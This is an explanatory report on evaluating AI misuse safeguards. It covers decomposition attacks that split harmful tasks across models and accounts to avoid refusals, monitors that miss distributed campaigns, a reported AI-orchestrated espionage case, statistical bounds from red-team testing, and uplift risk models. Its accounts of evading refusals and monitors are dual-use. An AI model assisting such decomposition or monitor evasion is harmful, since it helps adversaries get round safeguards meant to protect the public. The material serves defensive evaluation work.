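In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They assumed the attacker has access to two models. One is strong but refuses harmful requests, and the other is a weak open-weight model that answers any request but lacks the knowledge to complete the task. The attacker lacks that knowledge too, so the weak model has to divide up the task and combine the strong model's replies.

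Existing question sets were unsuitable for this experiment because weak models could already do well on some of them, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in a leading set. The group used GPT-4.1 to write new multiple-choice questions. It kept only those that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and several strong, more compliant models answered the same way. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 biology questions. The group also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

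For the biology questions, the researchers compared decomposition with four published kinds of jailbreak and with asking the strong model directly. Each method could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of the four jailbreaks | Task split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
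| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, the model that gave the fewest correct answers when asked directly. A developer that tried only these jailbreaks on GPT-5 would have seen a success rate below 19% and missed that decomposition reached 50.6%. For most of the other models, the best jailbreak worked about as well as decomposition or better. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little.

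GPT-5 still withheld much of the help. It answered only 48.3% of the smaller requests, so the attacker often had to work without an answer it had asked for. The final score of 50.6% also includes lucky guesses. If each question has four options, someone who knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score.

The researchers checked whether splitting up questions simply improves the models' reasoning. It lowered the score on questions that the strong model was willing to answer, so the gain on the harmful questions came from avoiding refusals. The gain was smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions.

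These figures measure knowledge on a short multiple-choice test. No expert confirmed the answer key, which is based on agreement between models, and an adversary doesn't usually have a list of options to choose from. The results still show that a model's refusal rate can be a very poor guide to how much of its knowledge an adversary can reach.

### Combining models that are safe alone

In that benchmark, the weak model mostly serves to get information out of the strong one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) studies a more equal division of work. It calls a model safe for a task if the model can't accomplish the task alone, either because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. Two models that are safe in this sense can still accomplish the task together if the strong one does the difficult,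 harmless part and the weak one does the easy, harmful part.

The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were six open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral. In 300 tests, the adversary had to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 2 model succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Llama 2 did no better when it handled both parts of the divided task itself, so the gain came from combining the two models.

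The gain was smaller on 130 hacking scripts. Mixtral succeeded on 11% alone and 22% with help from Claude 3 Opus, which succeeded on less than 2% alone. For explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, the combined rate was 30%, compared with 2% or less for either model alone. Success generally rose when the researchers replaced either model with a better one.

The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the programs and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The researchers didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so they couldn't say whether combining models works better than a good jailbreak. All the models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

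In the previous section's argument about the weakest model, an adversary refused by one model switches to another. Here the adversary keeps using both, and the strong model's developer never sees the harmful part, which the weaker model can handle on the adversary's own computer. Red teams therefore need access to other models, as in Clymer and colleagues' design. Jones and colleagues recommended continuing this testing for as long as a model is in use, since any new release by another company could make a new combination possible.

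### Agents and monitors in 2026

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that used agents instead of single answers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b directed several GPT-5.2 agents on a set of difficult practice hacking tasks. The open-weight model solved none of the tasks alone, but 37% to 40% of them when it directed the agents, none of which was given the full objective.

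The researchers then tested a monitor that reads one transcript at a time, as most monitors do. It caught nearly every attack that divided the task within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those that spread it over many conversations. The developer needs a monitor that checks many requests together, which researchers call a *stateful* defence.

#### Monitoring a user

The simplest stateful defence looks at everything one user has asked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built one that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old, and has a model judge them together. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful user above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 when it judged requests one at a time and 0.86 when it judged each user's requests together. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. An adversary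 who adapted to the defence could still make it flag many more innocent users.

#### Monitoring across accounts

This defence fails if the adversary has several accounts that the developer doesn't connect. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a model for review. In these tests, a campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests.

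| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Monitoring activity across accounts clearly helps, but the researchers wrote that it does not solve the problem. It also blocks a lot of harmless work. The final classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' study refused 0.05% of customers' queries, while this monitor interrupted about 30 times that share of harmless conversations in the busier test. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because one counts queries and the other counts conversations, but few developers would accept the higher rate for all their customers.

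The benefit also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a popular service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A developer that tests this kind of monitor on only the red team's activity will overestimate the benefit. The test needs a realistic amount of ordinary traffic, either recorded or simulated.

Six red-teamers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attacked it for two months. It unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreak attempts too, because people reused variants of the same attack under different accounts.

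Monitoring may not be enough if the developer can't link an adversary's accounts at all. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies under that condition, and none both stopped the attacks and spared ordinary users. In that case, identity checks matter for monitoring as well as for bans.

### What developers have found in real use

The experiments show that adversaries could benefit from decomposition, but they can't show whether anyone does it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separated three questions about any malicious use of an AI system:

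- *Plausibility*: can the system be used for this purpose at all? A red team answers this if it succeeds even once.
- *Performance*: how well does the system do it, at what cost, and how much better than other tools? Benchmarks, experiments and uplift studies address this.
- *Observed use*: do people do it in practice? Evidence comes from developers' monitoring, journalists and other investigators, and databases of incidents.

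The two 2025 experiments mostly concern performance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) describes the best-documented observed case of a divided task.

#### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it investigated and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld (2025), a security news outlet. The group had targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80% to 90% of the intrusion work.

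According to a summary by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, software outside Claude divided the operation into tasks that looked innocent individually, so Claude's refusals didn't prevent it. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts. These safeguards worked, but only after the attacks had begun.

Claude could have scored well on a test of openly harmful requests, but that score would have been little evidence that it could resist this campaign. A red team judged on whether it broke into a practice network would have had a reason to try what the group did.

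#### Reports from 2026

Developers have since reported activity on a much larger scale. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites two cases that Anthropic disclosed that year. In the largest campaign Anthropic had reported, someone used more than 3,500 accounts for over 151 million exchanges in three months. A shared prompt linked the accounts. In the other, a *relay* (a service that forwards its customers' requests) sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days.

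The paper is about people who copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so neither case is evidence of help with weapons or hacking. Both matter here because some organisations evidently get accounts by the thousand. A safety argument that assumes an adversary will struggle to replace a banned account may hold for a lone novice, but not for such an organisation. The relay averaged only about six requests per account per day, too few for an account to stand out by volume.

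Anthropic also published a threat report, *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists 37 group labels for this report and one for the 2025 espionage report. The difference is weak evidence of a rise in misuse, because the 2025 report covered a single campaign and a developer may also list more groups when it has better monitoring or investigates more kinds of misuse.

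#### What field cases add

Goldstein and Sastry recommended looking at the application, the actor and the frequency in observed cases. In the espionage campaign, the application was a long intrusion operation against many targets, and the actor was a state, not a novice. A developer could use those facts to set the goal and the threat actor for its next red-team test, but one published campaign provides almost no evidence about frequency.

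The main difficulty is that a developer may log every request and still not know that some of them belonged to an attack. When the adversary runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer has no log of those requests. Nobody knows how many campaigns like the one in September 2025 went unnoticed, or how much of that operation took place outside Anthropic's service.

Detected cases can also misrepresent how often adversaries use each method. Suppose 100 campaigns each stay within one conversation and another 100 are each spread over many. A monitor that catches all of the first kind and 20% of the second will find 120 campaigns, only 20 of them spread out. The developer might conclude that this method is rare, even though half the campaigns use it. Goldstein and Sastry warned that collecting more data may not correct such a bias if the hidden cases differ from the visible ones.

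Red teams can help by running campaigns that the developer knows about. If a team carries out 20 divided tasks amid normal traffic and the monitors flag four, the developer has a rough detection rate for campaigns of that type, but not for methods the team didn't think of. In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party was checking whether companies catch particular kinds of misuse.

In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT to plan it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite the case as an example of misuse through separate questions. He asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but did not ask directly how to build a bomb. However, he may not have been trying to evade safeguards, and it is unclear how much the answers helped him.

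Field evidence also goes out of date. Adversaries who ignored an earlier model may find the next one useful, so the absence of one kind of misuse in 2025 is poor evidence that a model released in late 2026 won't be misused that way.

### Does splitting up a task require an expert?

One reply is that only an expert can divide a dangerous project into harmless questions, because doing so requires knowing what the parts are, which answers are missing and how everything fits together. Someone who knows that much may not need the model, and the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case doesn't know enough to do this. On this view, a developer concerned about novices can concentrate on openly harmful requests.

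The espionage campaign is consistent with this, since a state can employ experts. So is the 43% result from Jones and colleagues, because people decided how to split that task. But once an expert has worked out how to split a task, people without that expertise could reuse the method, much as novices can use a published jailbreak.

The automated experiments are stronger evidence against the reply. In the covert-misuse benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B divided up the questions, though it scored close to chance when it tried to answer them itself. Gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from zero to at least 37% when it could direct stronger agents. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggested that weak models without safeguards can serve as cheap, imperfect substitutes for non-experts. Even if these models are poor substitutes for novices, a novice can download one and let it do the planning.

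How much this helps a novice probably depends on the domain. In the hacking tasks, software could check whether an attempt had succeeded, so a supervisor with little understanding could keep trying. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did no better at the core biology tasks with models than without, even though they could ask directly for what they wanted. Someone who had to get the same help in pieces would presumably find it harder. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for novices in biology, at least with models like those of mid-2025, but much less convincing for cyberattacks.

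A developer that relies on the reply can test it by giving novices an open-weight assistant and accounts on the safeguarded model, letting them divide a safe proxy task however they like, and judging them only on whether they complete it. A second group would get only the open-weight assistant. If the first group does clearly better, the safeguarded model is giving novices useful help, even if a grader finds nothing harmful in any of its answers.

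## Deciding whether the safeguards held

Many red-team results, such as a bounty that nobody won or a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find, don't clearly show whether the safeguards held. To decide, the developer has to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would still allow and compare that with a level it has already agreed is too high.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in H hours is e^(−λH), which falls to 5% when λH is about 3. So if they find none in H hours, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/H. FAR.AI used the same rule, with attacks in place of hours, to calculate its lower limit on the cost of a break.

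| Hours without a success | Upper bound on the rate, per hour | Successes this allows in 100,000 hours of public attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

If testers spend 3,000 hours without getting past the safeguards, the public could still succeed as many as 100 times in 100,000 hours of trying, though the real number may be far lower, or zero. To lower that upper limit to one success, the developer would need about 150 people to work full time for a year without finding anything.

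The bounty on Claude Fable 5, with a little over 1,000 hours of testing, could not rule out about 300 successes, which is 11 times as many as people would find at the rate of Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration.

Even these bounds depend on the constant rate, which is unrealistic for at least three reasons.

Testers get better at breaking a system as they work on it. Suppose nobody can break a system without first spending 40 hours learning its safeguards, and 100 testers each stop after 30 hours. They will find nothing in 3,000 hours of work, however many weaknesses the system has. The bound of one success per 1,000 hours then doesn't apply to an adversary who can spend 150 hours. The developer should look at how many testers worked for as long as the adversary could, as well as at the total hours.

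The bound also covers only independent discoveries. Once one person publishes a jailbreak, thousands of others may succeed within minutes.

Finally, skill varies widely. If one person in 1,000 has the right combination of skills, a test with 100 randomly chosen people has a 90% chance of including no such person, while 10,000 members of the public will include about ten. Unequal skill can also make the bound too pessimistic, since a team of specialists probably finds more per hour than the public would.

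The bound is still useful for checking exaggerated claims. If it allows too many successes even under the convenient assumption of a constant success rate, the test was too short. If it is low enough, the developer still has to show that its testers resembled the adversary.

### From hours of evasion to yearly risk

Clymer and colleagues proposed using the time needed to evade safeguards to estimate how much harm an adversary could do with jailbreaks, which a count of jailbreaks doesn't show. Each tester's results form a *safeguard evasion cost curve*, which shows how many harmful requests the tester got answered after a given number of hours of trying. The developer adds the delays from the separate ban evaluation, combines the curves, and extrapolates them beyond the longest time any tester worked. A developer that tests only occasionally has to be especially careful with this extrapolation,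 because its estimate must hold until the next test.

Sometimes the curves are enough to show that a novice gains nothing from using the AI assistant, because evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues built an *uplift model*, which uses the curves to estimate how much damage the assistant adds each year. The table lists its symbols in slightly simplified notation.

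| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| t | Time that an actor invests in an attempt | – |
| f(t) | How common each value of t is among actors (a probability density) | Threat experts |
| pₙ(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Threat experts |
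| pᵤ(t) | The same with an unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| pₛ(t) | The same with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated |
| r | Number of harmful requests answered so far | – |
| Q | Requests per day that an actor makes to the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red-team test |

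The risk without the assistant, Rₙ, and the risk with the safeguarded assistant, Rₛ, are:

Rₙ = aD ∫ pₙ(t) f(t) dt

Rₛ = aD ∫ pₛ(t) f(t) dt

Each integral is the average chance of success across all actors. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

U = Rₛ − Rₙ

The red team's result enters through one more equation:

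pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q)

An actor needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards. Safeguards add E(r) to that time, but the actor has the same chance of success at the end.

The published equation for Rₙ contains pᵤ, which should be pₙ according to the paper's definitions. This must be a misprint. A developer who copied the equation would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one, and the uplift would almost never be above zero.

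### A worked case

The following figures are invented. Half of all actors give up after 15 days, 30% after 60 days and 20% after 180 days. An actor who works for t days succeeds with probability t/3600 without a model and t/600 with an unsafeguarded one. The safeguards triple the time needed, because every day of useful work requires two more days of evasion, so the probability of success with the safeguarded model is t/1800.

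| Time invested | Share of actors | No model | Unsafeguarded model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 50% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 60 days | 30% | 1.7% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 180 days | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Average per attempt | | 1.7% | 10.3% | 3.4% |

The unsafeguarded model raises the average chance of success by 8.5 percentage points and the safeguarded model raises it by 1.7, so the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift. The misprinted equation would give the safeguarded model an uplift of minus 6.8 points, which would mean that misuse is harder with the model than without it.

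Whether removing 80% of the uplift is enough depends partly on how many attempts there are. If there are ten a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage, the safeguarded model adds about $171 million of expected damage a year. A developer with a threshold of $200 million would release it. With 20 attempts a year, the added damage would be about $342 million, which is over the threshold, so the same safeguards would not be enough.

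The safeguards' effect also depends on the shape of the evasion curve. Suppose that instead of spending two days on evasion for each day of work, an actor spends 40 days finding a universal jailbreak and then works freely. Someone with 60 days loses 40 of them either way. But someone with 180 days gets 140 days of useful work instead of 60, and their chance of success rises from 10% to 23.3%. If people with only 15 days work without the model, the average chance of success is 5.9%, and the safeguards remove only 51% of the uplift. A developer that measured evasion time only for a medium-sized project would miss this difference.

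### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues listed six assumptions. They admitted that some are false but thought a developer could make all of them conservative, meaning any error would overstate the risk.

- Novices can succeed only by investing at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
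- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Actors make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but spend extra time on evasion.
- Actors want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

It is doubtful that the number of attempts stays fixed, because a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. The developer can allow for this by choosing a higher value of a, though it will have little evidence for any particular value. The assistant might also raise D by helping someone cause more damage, as well as shortening the work.

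An adversary who divides a project into harmless-looking questions changes the requests they make. The red team in this design may also split up its requests, so its evasion curves should include some of the benefit of doing so. The curves will understate that benefit if the testers are worse at dividing the work than the adversary's own AI assistant.

The last assumption affects the design of the red team's test. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole question set in an afternoon, before the daily update fixes it. A novice would use only a few answers before that update. The test therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes first. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to confirm that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. That limit may be reasonable for laboratory work, but software that breaks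 into networks could use hundreds of answers a day, and the test would then make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

### The argument as a tree of claims

The uplift estimate is one part of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues arranged the whole argument so that each claim rests on the ones indented below it:

- The assistant does not raise the risk of misuse above the threshold.
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
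  - With the safeguards and policies in place, its help along that path does not exceed the threshold.
    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - The evaluations give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead.
      - The main red-team test does not make the safeguards look stronger than they are.
      - The separate test of account bans does not either.
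      - The uplift model does not understate the present risk.
      - The simulation does not understate how fast risk would rise if the safeguards suddenly failed.
    - That upper bound is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is available.

The claim about the main test depends on four other claims, about the questions, the safeguards under test, the testers, and whether the model behaves as it would with customers. This layout lets a critic point to the exact claim they reject. If a developer reports only "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak", readers have to guess what else it assumed.

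The tree also shows that the red team supports only a small part of the argument. It lists mainly expert assessment as evidence for the claims about the path to harm, the choice of questions, the uplift model and the simulation. If the experts overlooked a second path to harm, the argument fails even if the red-team results are excellent.

Small doubts also add up. The tree has 11 claims at its lowest levels. If a developer were 95% sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 57% sure that all 11 were true. One false claim may not push the risk above the threshold, since cautious choices elsewhere may make up for it, but the developer should check which claims lack that protection.

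### One month to respond

The threshold applies for as long as people can use the model, so the developer has to act before the risk passes it. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that promises not to release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold, to keep testing after release, and to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. The correction could be better safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

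To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a deployment in which people begin misuse attempts on random days and a universal jailbreak then suddenly defeats the safeguards. From that day, everyone with an attempt under way progresses as fast as they would with an unsafeguarded model. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to exploit the jailbreak.

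In the invented case, an actor with 60 days has a 3.3% chance of success if the safeguards hold. If a jailbreak appears on day 30, the actor has by then done as much work as a user facing no safeguards does in 10 days. The actor then works at full speed for the remaining 30 days, which brings the total to 40 days' worth of work and raises the chance of success to 6.7%.

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix seems to count the progress before the jailbreak twice, which would give 8.3%. The error overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it, but developers should still correct it before using the simulation.

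A repair within 30 days prevents some of this harm. For attempts that begin on the day the jailbreak appears, the average chance of success is 5.9% if the developer repairs the safeguards after 30 days and 10.3% if it never does. The repair doesn't stop actors who need only 15 days, because they have finished by then. Clymer and colleagues said that they had no solution for threats that develop faster than a developer can respond.

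The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, or when. This is probably too optimistic for a jailbreak that gets into the news, since people who had been waiting for one may all start in the same week. Drills would help the developer respond quickly, and Clymer and colleagues suggested running them before release to learn how long it takes to notice a new jailbreak and fix it or shut off access.

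### Are the inputs only guesses?

Most of the numbers in the uplift model are expert estimates, which nobody can check against experience because large-scale attacks of the relevant kind are rare. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, specialists greatly overestimated how many novices would complete harmless tasks. Experts may be no more accurate when they estimate pₙ and pᵤ for dangerous tasks.

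Clymer and colleagues replied that their toy model had highly uncertain parameters, but that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advised caution wherever a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details, and suggested cautious values for uncertain inputs, though such values can also produce false alarms.

A developer that judges its safeguards without a risk model still makes assumptions about the number of misuse attempts and the damage they would do, but critics can't see those assumptions. However, a precise figure from a risk model can give an audience more confidence than the inputs justify, so the developer should publish how the result changes with each input.

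In the worked case, doubling a or D doubles the uplift but leaves the share that the safeguards remove at 80%. Underestimating the unsafeguarded model has a larger effect. If the true chance of success with that model is t/300 instead of t/600, safeguards that triple the time leave a chance of t/900. The remaining uplift is then 5.1 percentage points instead of 1.7, so a twofold error in the capability evaluation has tripled it. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether either keeps the uplift below the threshold.

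The UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the paper, has presented the method as one path among several. The alternatives in its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* include arguing that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, and making society more resilient, for example by securing critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the same equations, resilience lowers the damage D or the chances of success, while safeguards raise the evasion cost E(r).

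### The standards that developers set themselves

Developers' published policies mostly state the required level of safety in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm internally, and show outsiders, that they are sufficient. The framework addresses severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. According to The Decoder, a model that reaches High capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development.

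In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training. This means judging whether safeguards are sufficient throughout training, rather than only once just before launch.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether safeguards are "sufficient". In the worked case, they remove 80% of the uplift, but an attempt is still twice as likely to succeed as it would be without the model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for similar vagueness in its rules for misaligned models, which list several kinds of evidence without specifying which of them would be enough. A list of acceptable evidence can't replace a threshold for misuse either.

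Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy required red-teaming to show that threat actors with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to be able to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. This applied to models that needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so this standard is no longer current. The standard covered more than a count of jailbreaks does, because it included the adversary's resources, the reliability of the answers and the other tools available. But the words "highly unlikely" and "greatly" were too vague for a red team to tell whether 3.4% against 1.7% was a pass.

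The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework rely on a safety case. A model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels may go on general release only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. This makes clear who is responsible, but the strictness of the standard depends on what that body accepts.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Their protections must also withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written an example of the document a developer might produce under the Code. In it, the developer identifies and analyses risks before deciding whether to accept them. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance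 framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI, but it still bases its decisions about severe risks on its *Preparedness Framework*.

The American draft guidelines similarly recommend a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the organisation tolerates. In the worked case, the estimate of $171 million is about 15% below the threshold of $200 million. That is almost no margin given how uncertain the inputs are, because two extra attempts a year would push the estimate over the threshold.

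#### Standards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's standard can also change in response to what its rivals release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above medium risk.

If adversaries can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, another one adds little to their chances of causing harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft also concerns this added, or marginal, risk.

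But this reasoning fails when every developer uses it. Suppose two developers release equally capable models without safeguards. Each counts the other's model among the tools that adversaries already have, so each calculates an uplift of zero. Both pass, although an attempt now succeeds 10.3% of the time instead of 1.7%. A developer can avoid this by also reporting its model's uplift over a world without comparable AI models, and treating that figure as a reason to act together with its competitors.

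### Grading the jailbreaks that testers find

Red teams often find weaknesses, and the developer has to decide how serious they are. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware, the scale has four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
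|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
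| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The components are grouped into severity and likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use is therefore unimportant on this scale if it gives the attacker nothing new. The developer still can't ignore a jailbreak that scores zero, but its ordinary policies and security practices should be enough to handle it.

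The four components closely resemble those in Anthropic's earlier draft, as SecurityBrief UK described it. A single scale for several companies is an improvement because a red team working for two developers can report its findings to both in the same terms.

The scale would distinguish some results that look alike when described only as a "universal jailbreak". The two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues applied to Claude Opus 4 made it much worse at science questions. A cyber jailbreak that weakened the model's abilities as much would probably score lower for capability gain. The jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 appeared to leave its hacking skills intact, so they would presumably score higher.

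Ease of discovery is a less stable measure because it can change suddenly even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. The UK institute's testers had privileged access, which counts towards a low score. But if one of them leaked a jailbreak that works from an ordinary account, the jailbreak's score would rise from 0 to 3. A developer that postpones a repair because a jailbreak is hard to find is relying on nobody publishing it.

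The scale has other limits. It covers only cyberattacks, so a developer can't use it for biological risks. It also rates only individual jailbreaks, so it misses adversaries who get help through harmless-looking questions. Ten low-rated jailbreaks might also be more dangerous together than one high-rated jailbreak if they cover different stages of an attack.

Kumari wrote in *Explained* that the scale is meant to help organisations find the most serious weaknesses and decide what to fix first. Whether to release a model is a separate decision. A developer could base that decision partly on the scale by declaring in advance that it won't release a model with an unrepaired jailbreak rated critical. The Forum is taking comments on the scale until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

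### Who decides

In most cases, the developer decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published its own framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum acknowledged that setting thresholds and developing protections for these risks can be difficult.

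Developers lose money when a release is late, so they have a reason to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. Outsiders who find weaknesses have little power to correct this. FAR.AI, led by Gleave, tests models for many developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity. The developers alone also decide when to make repairs, and they don't guarantee that they will make any.

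A shared severity scale would narrow these disputes but not end them. To score capability gain, someone has to decide which other tools an attacker could use and how good they are. A developer that decides this alone can still lower the rating.

Separating the measurement from the decision would help more. An independent group could hold the questions, grade the answers and estimate the resources needed to evade the safeguards. The developer would publish its threshold before the test and decide afterwards whether to release the model. It could still release a model that had failed, but it would have to do so openly. This is close to the British five-step process.

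### When a verdict expires

A verdict that the safeguards held can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. After release, more people attack it, better AI assistants become available, and parts of the path to harm that don't involve AI may get easier. Clymer and colleagues therefore wanted the red team to keep working throughout the deployment, possibly as a permanent bounty. The developer can then use the results to update its risk estimate continuously, whereas an annual test can leave a published jailbreak out of the estimate for months.

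Continuous testing won't detect every change, because some inputs to the risk model come from experts rather than the red team. Suppose free tools improve until an unaided novice's chance of success rises from t/3600 to t/1800. In the worked case, the safeguarded model then gives no uplift, so the developer's figures look better even though attempts with its model succeed as often as before and unaided attempts succeed twice as often. The developer therefore has to ask its experts for new estimates from time to time and report the total risk along with the uplift.

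The baseline in the Forum's severity scale moves in the same way. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028. An old rating should therefore include its date and a list of the tools the raters used for comparison.

The standard can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer that adopts a stricter standard has to decide whether models already on the market must meet it. The developer can quickly recalculate an old verdict if the testers recorded the evasion curves, the threshold and the assumptions, but someone will have to repeat the test if they recorded only the word "sufficient".

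A fixed expiry date is a sensible addition to continuous testing, because the people watching for changes may miss one. The developer should also name the events that end a verdict early, such as a public jailbreak that works on most of the test questions, a new tool for the model, or a much more capable assistant for attackers. Without such a list, staff who notice a problem must persuade colleagues that it is serious enough to reopen the decision, while customers are already using the model. The European code similarly requires a company to update its assessment when it has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds.
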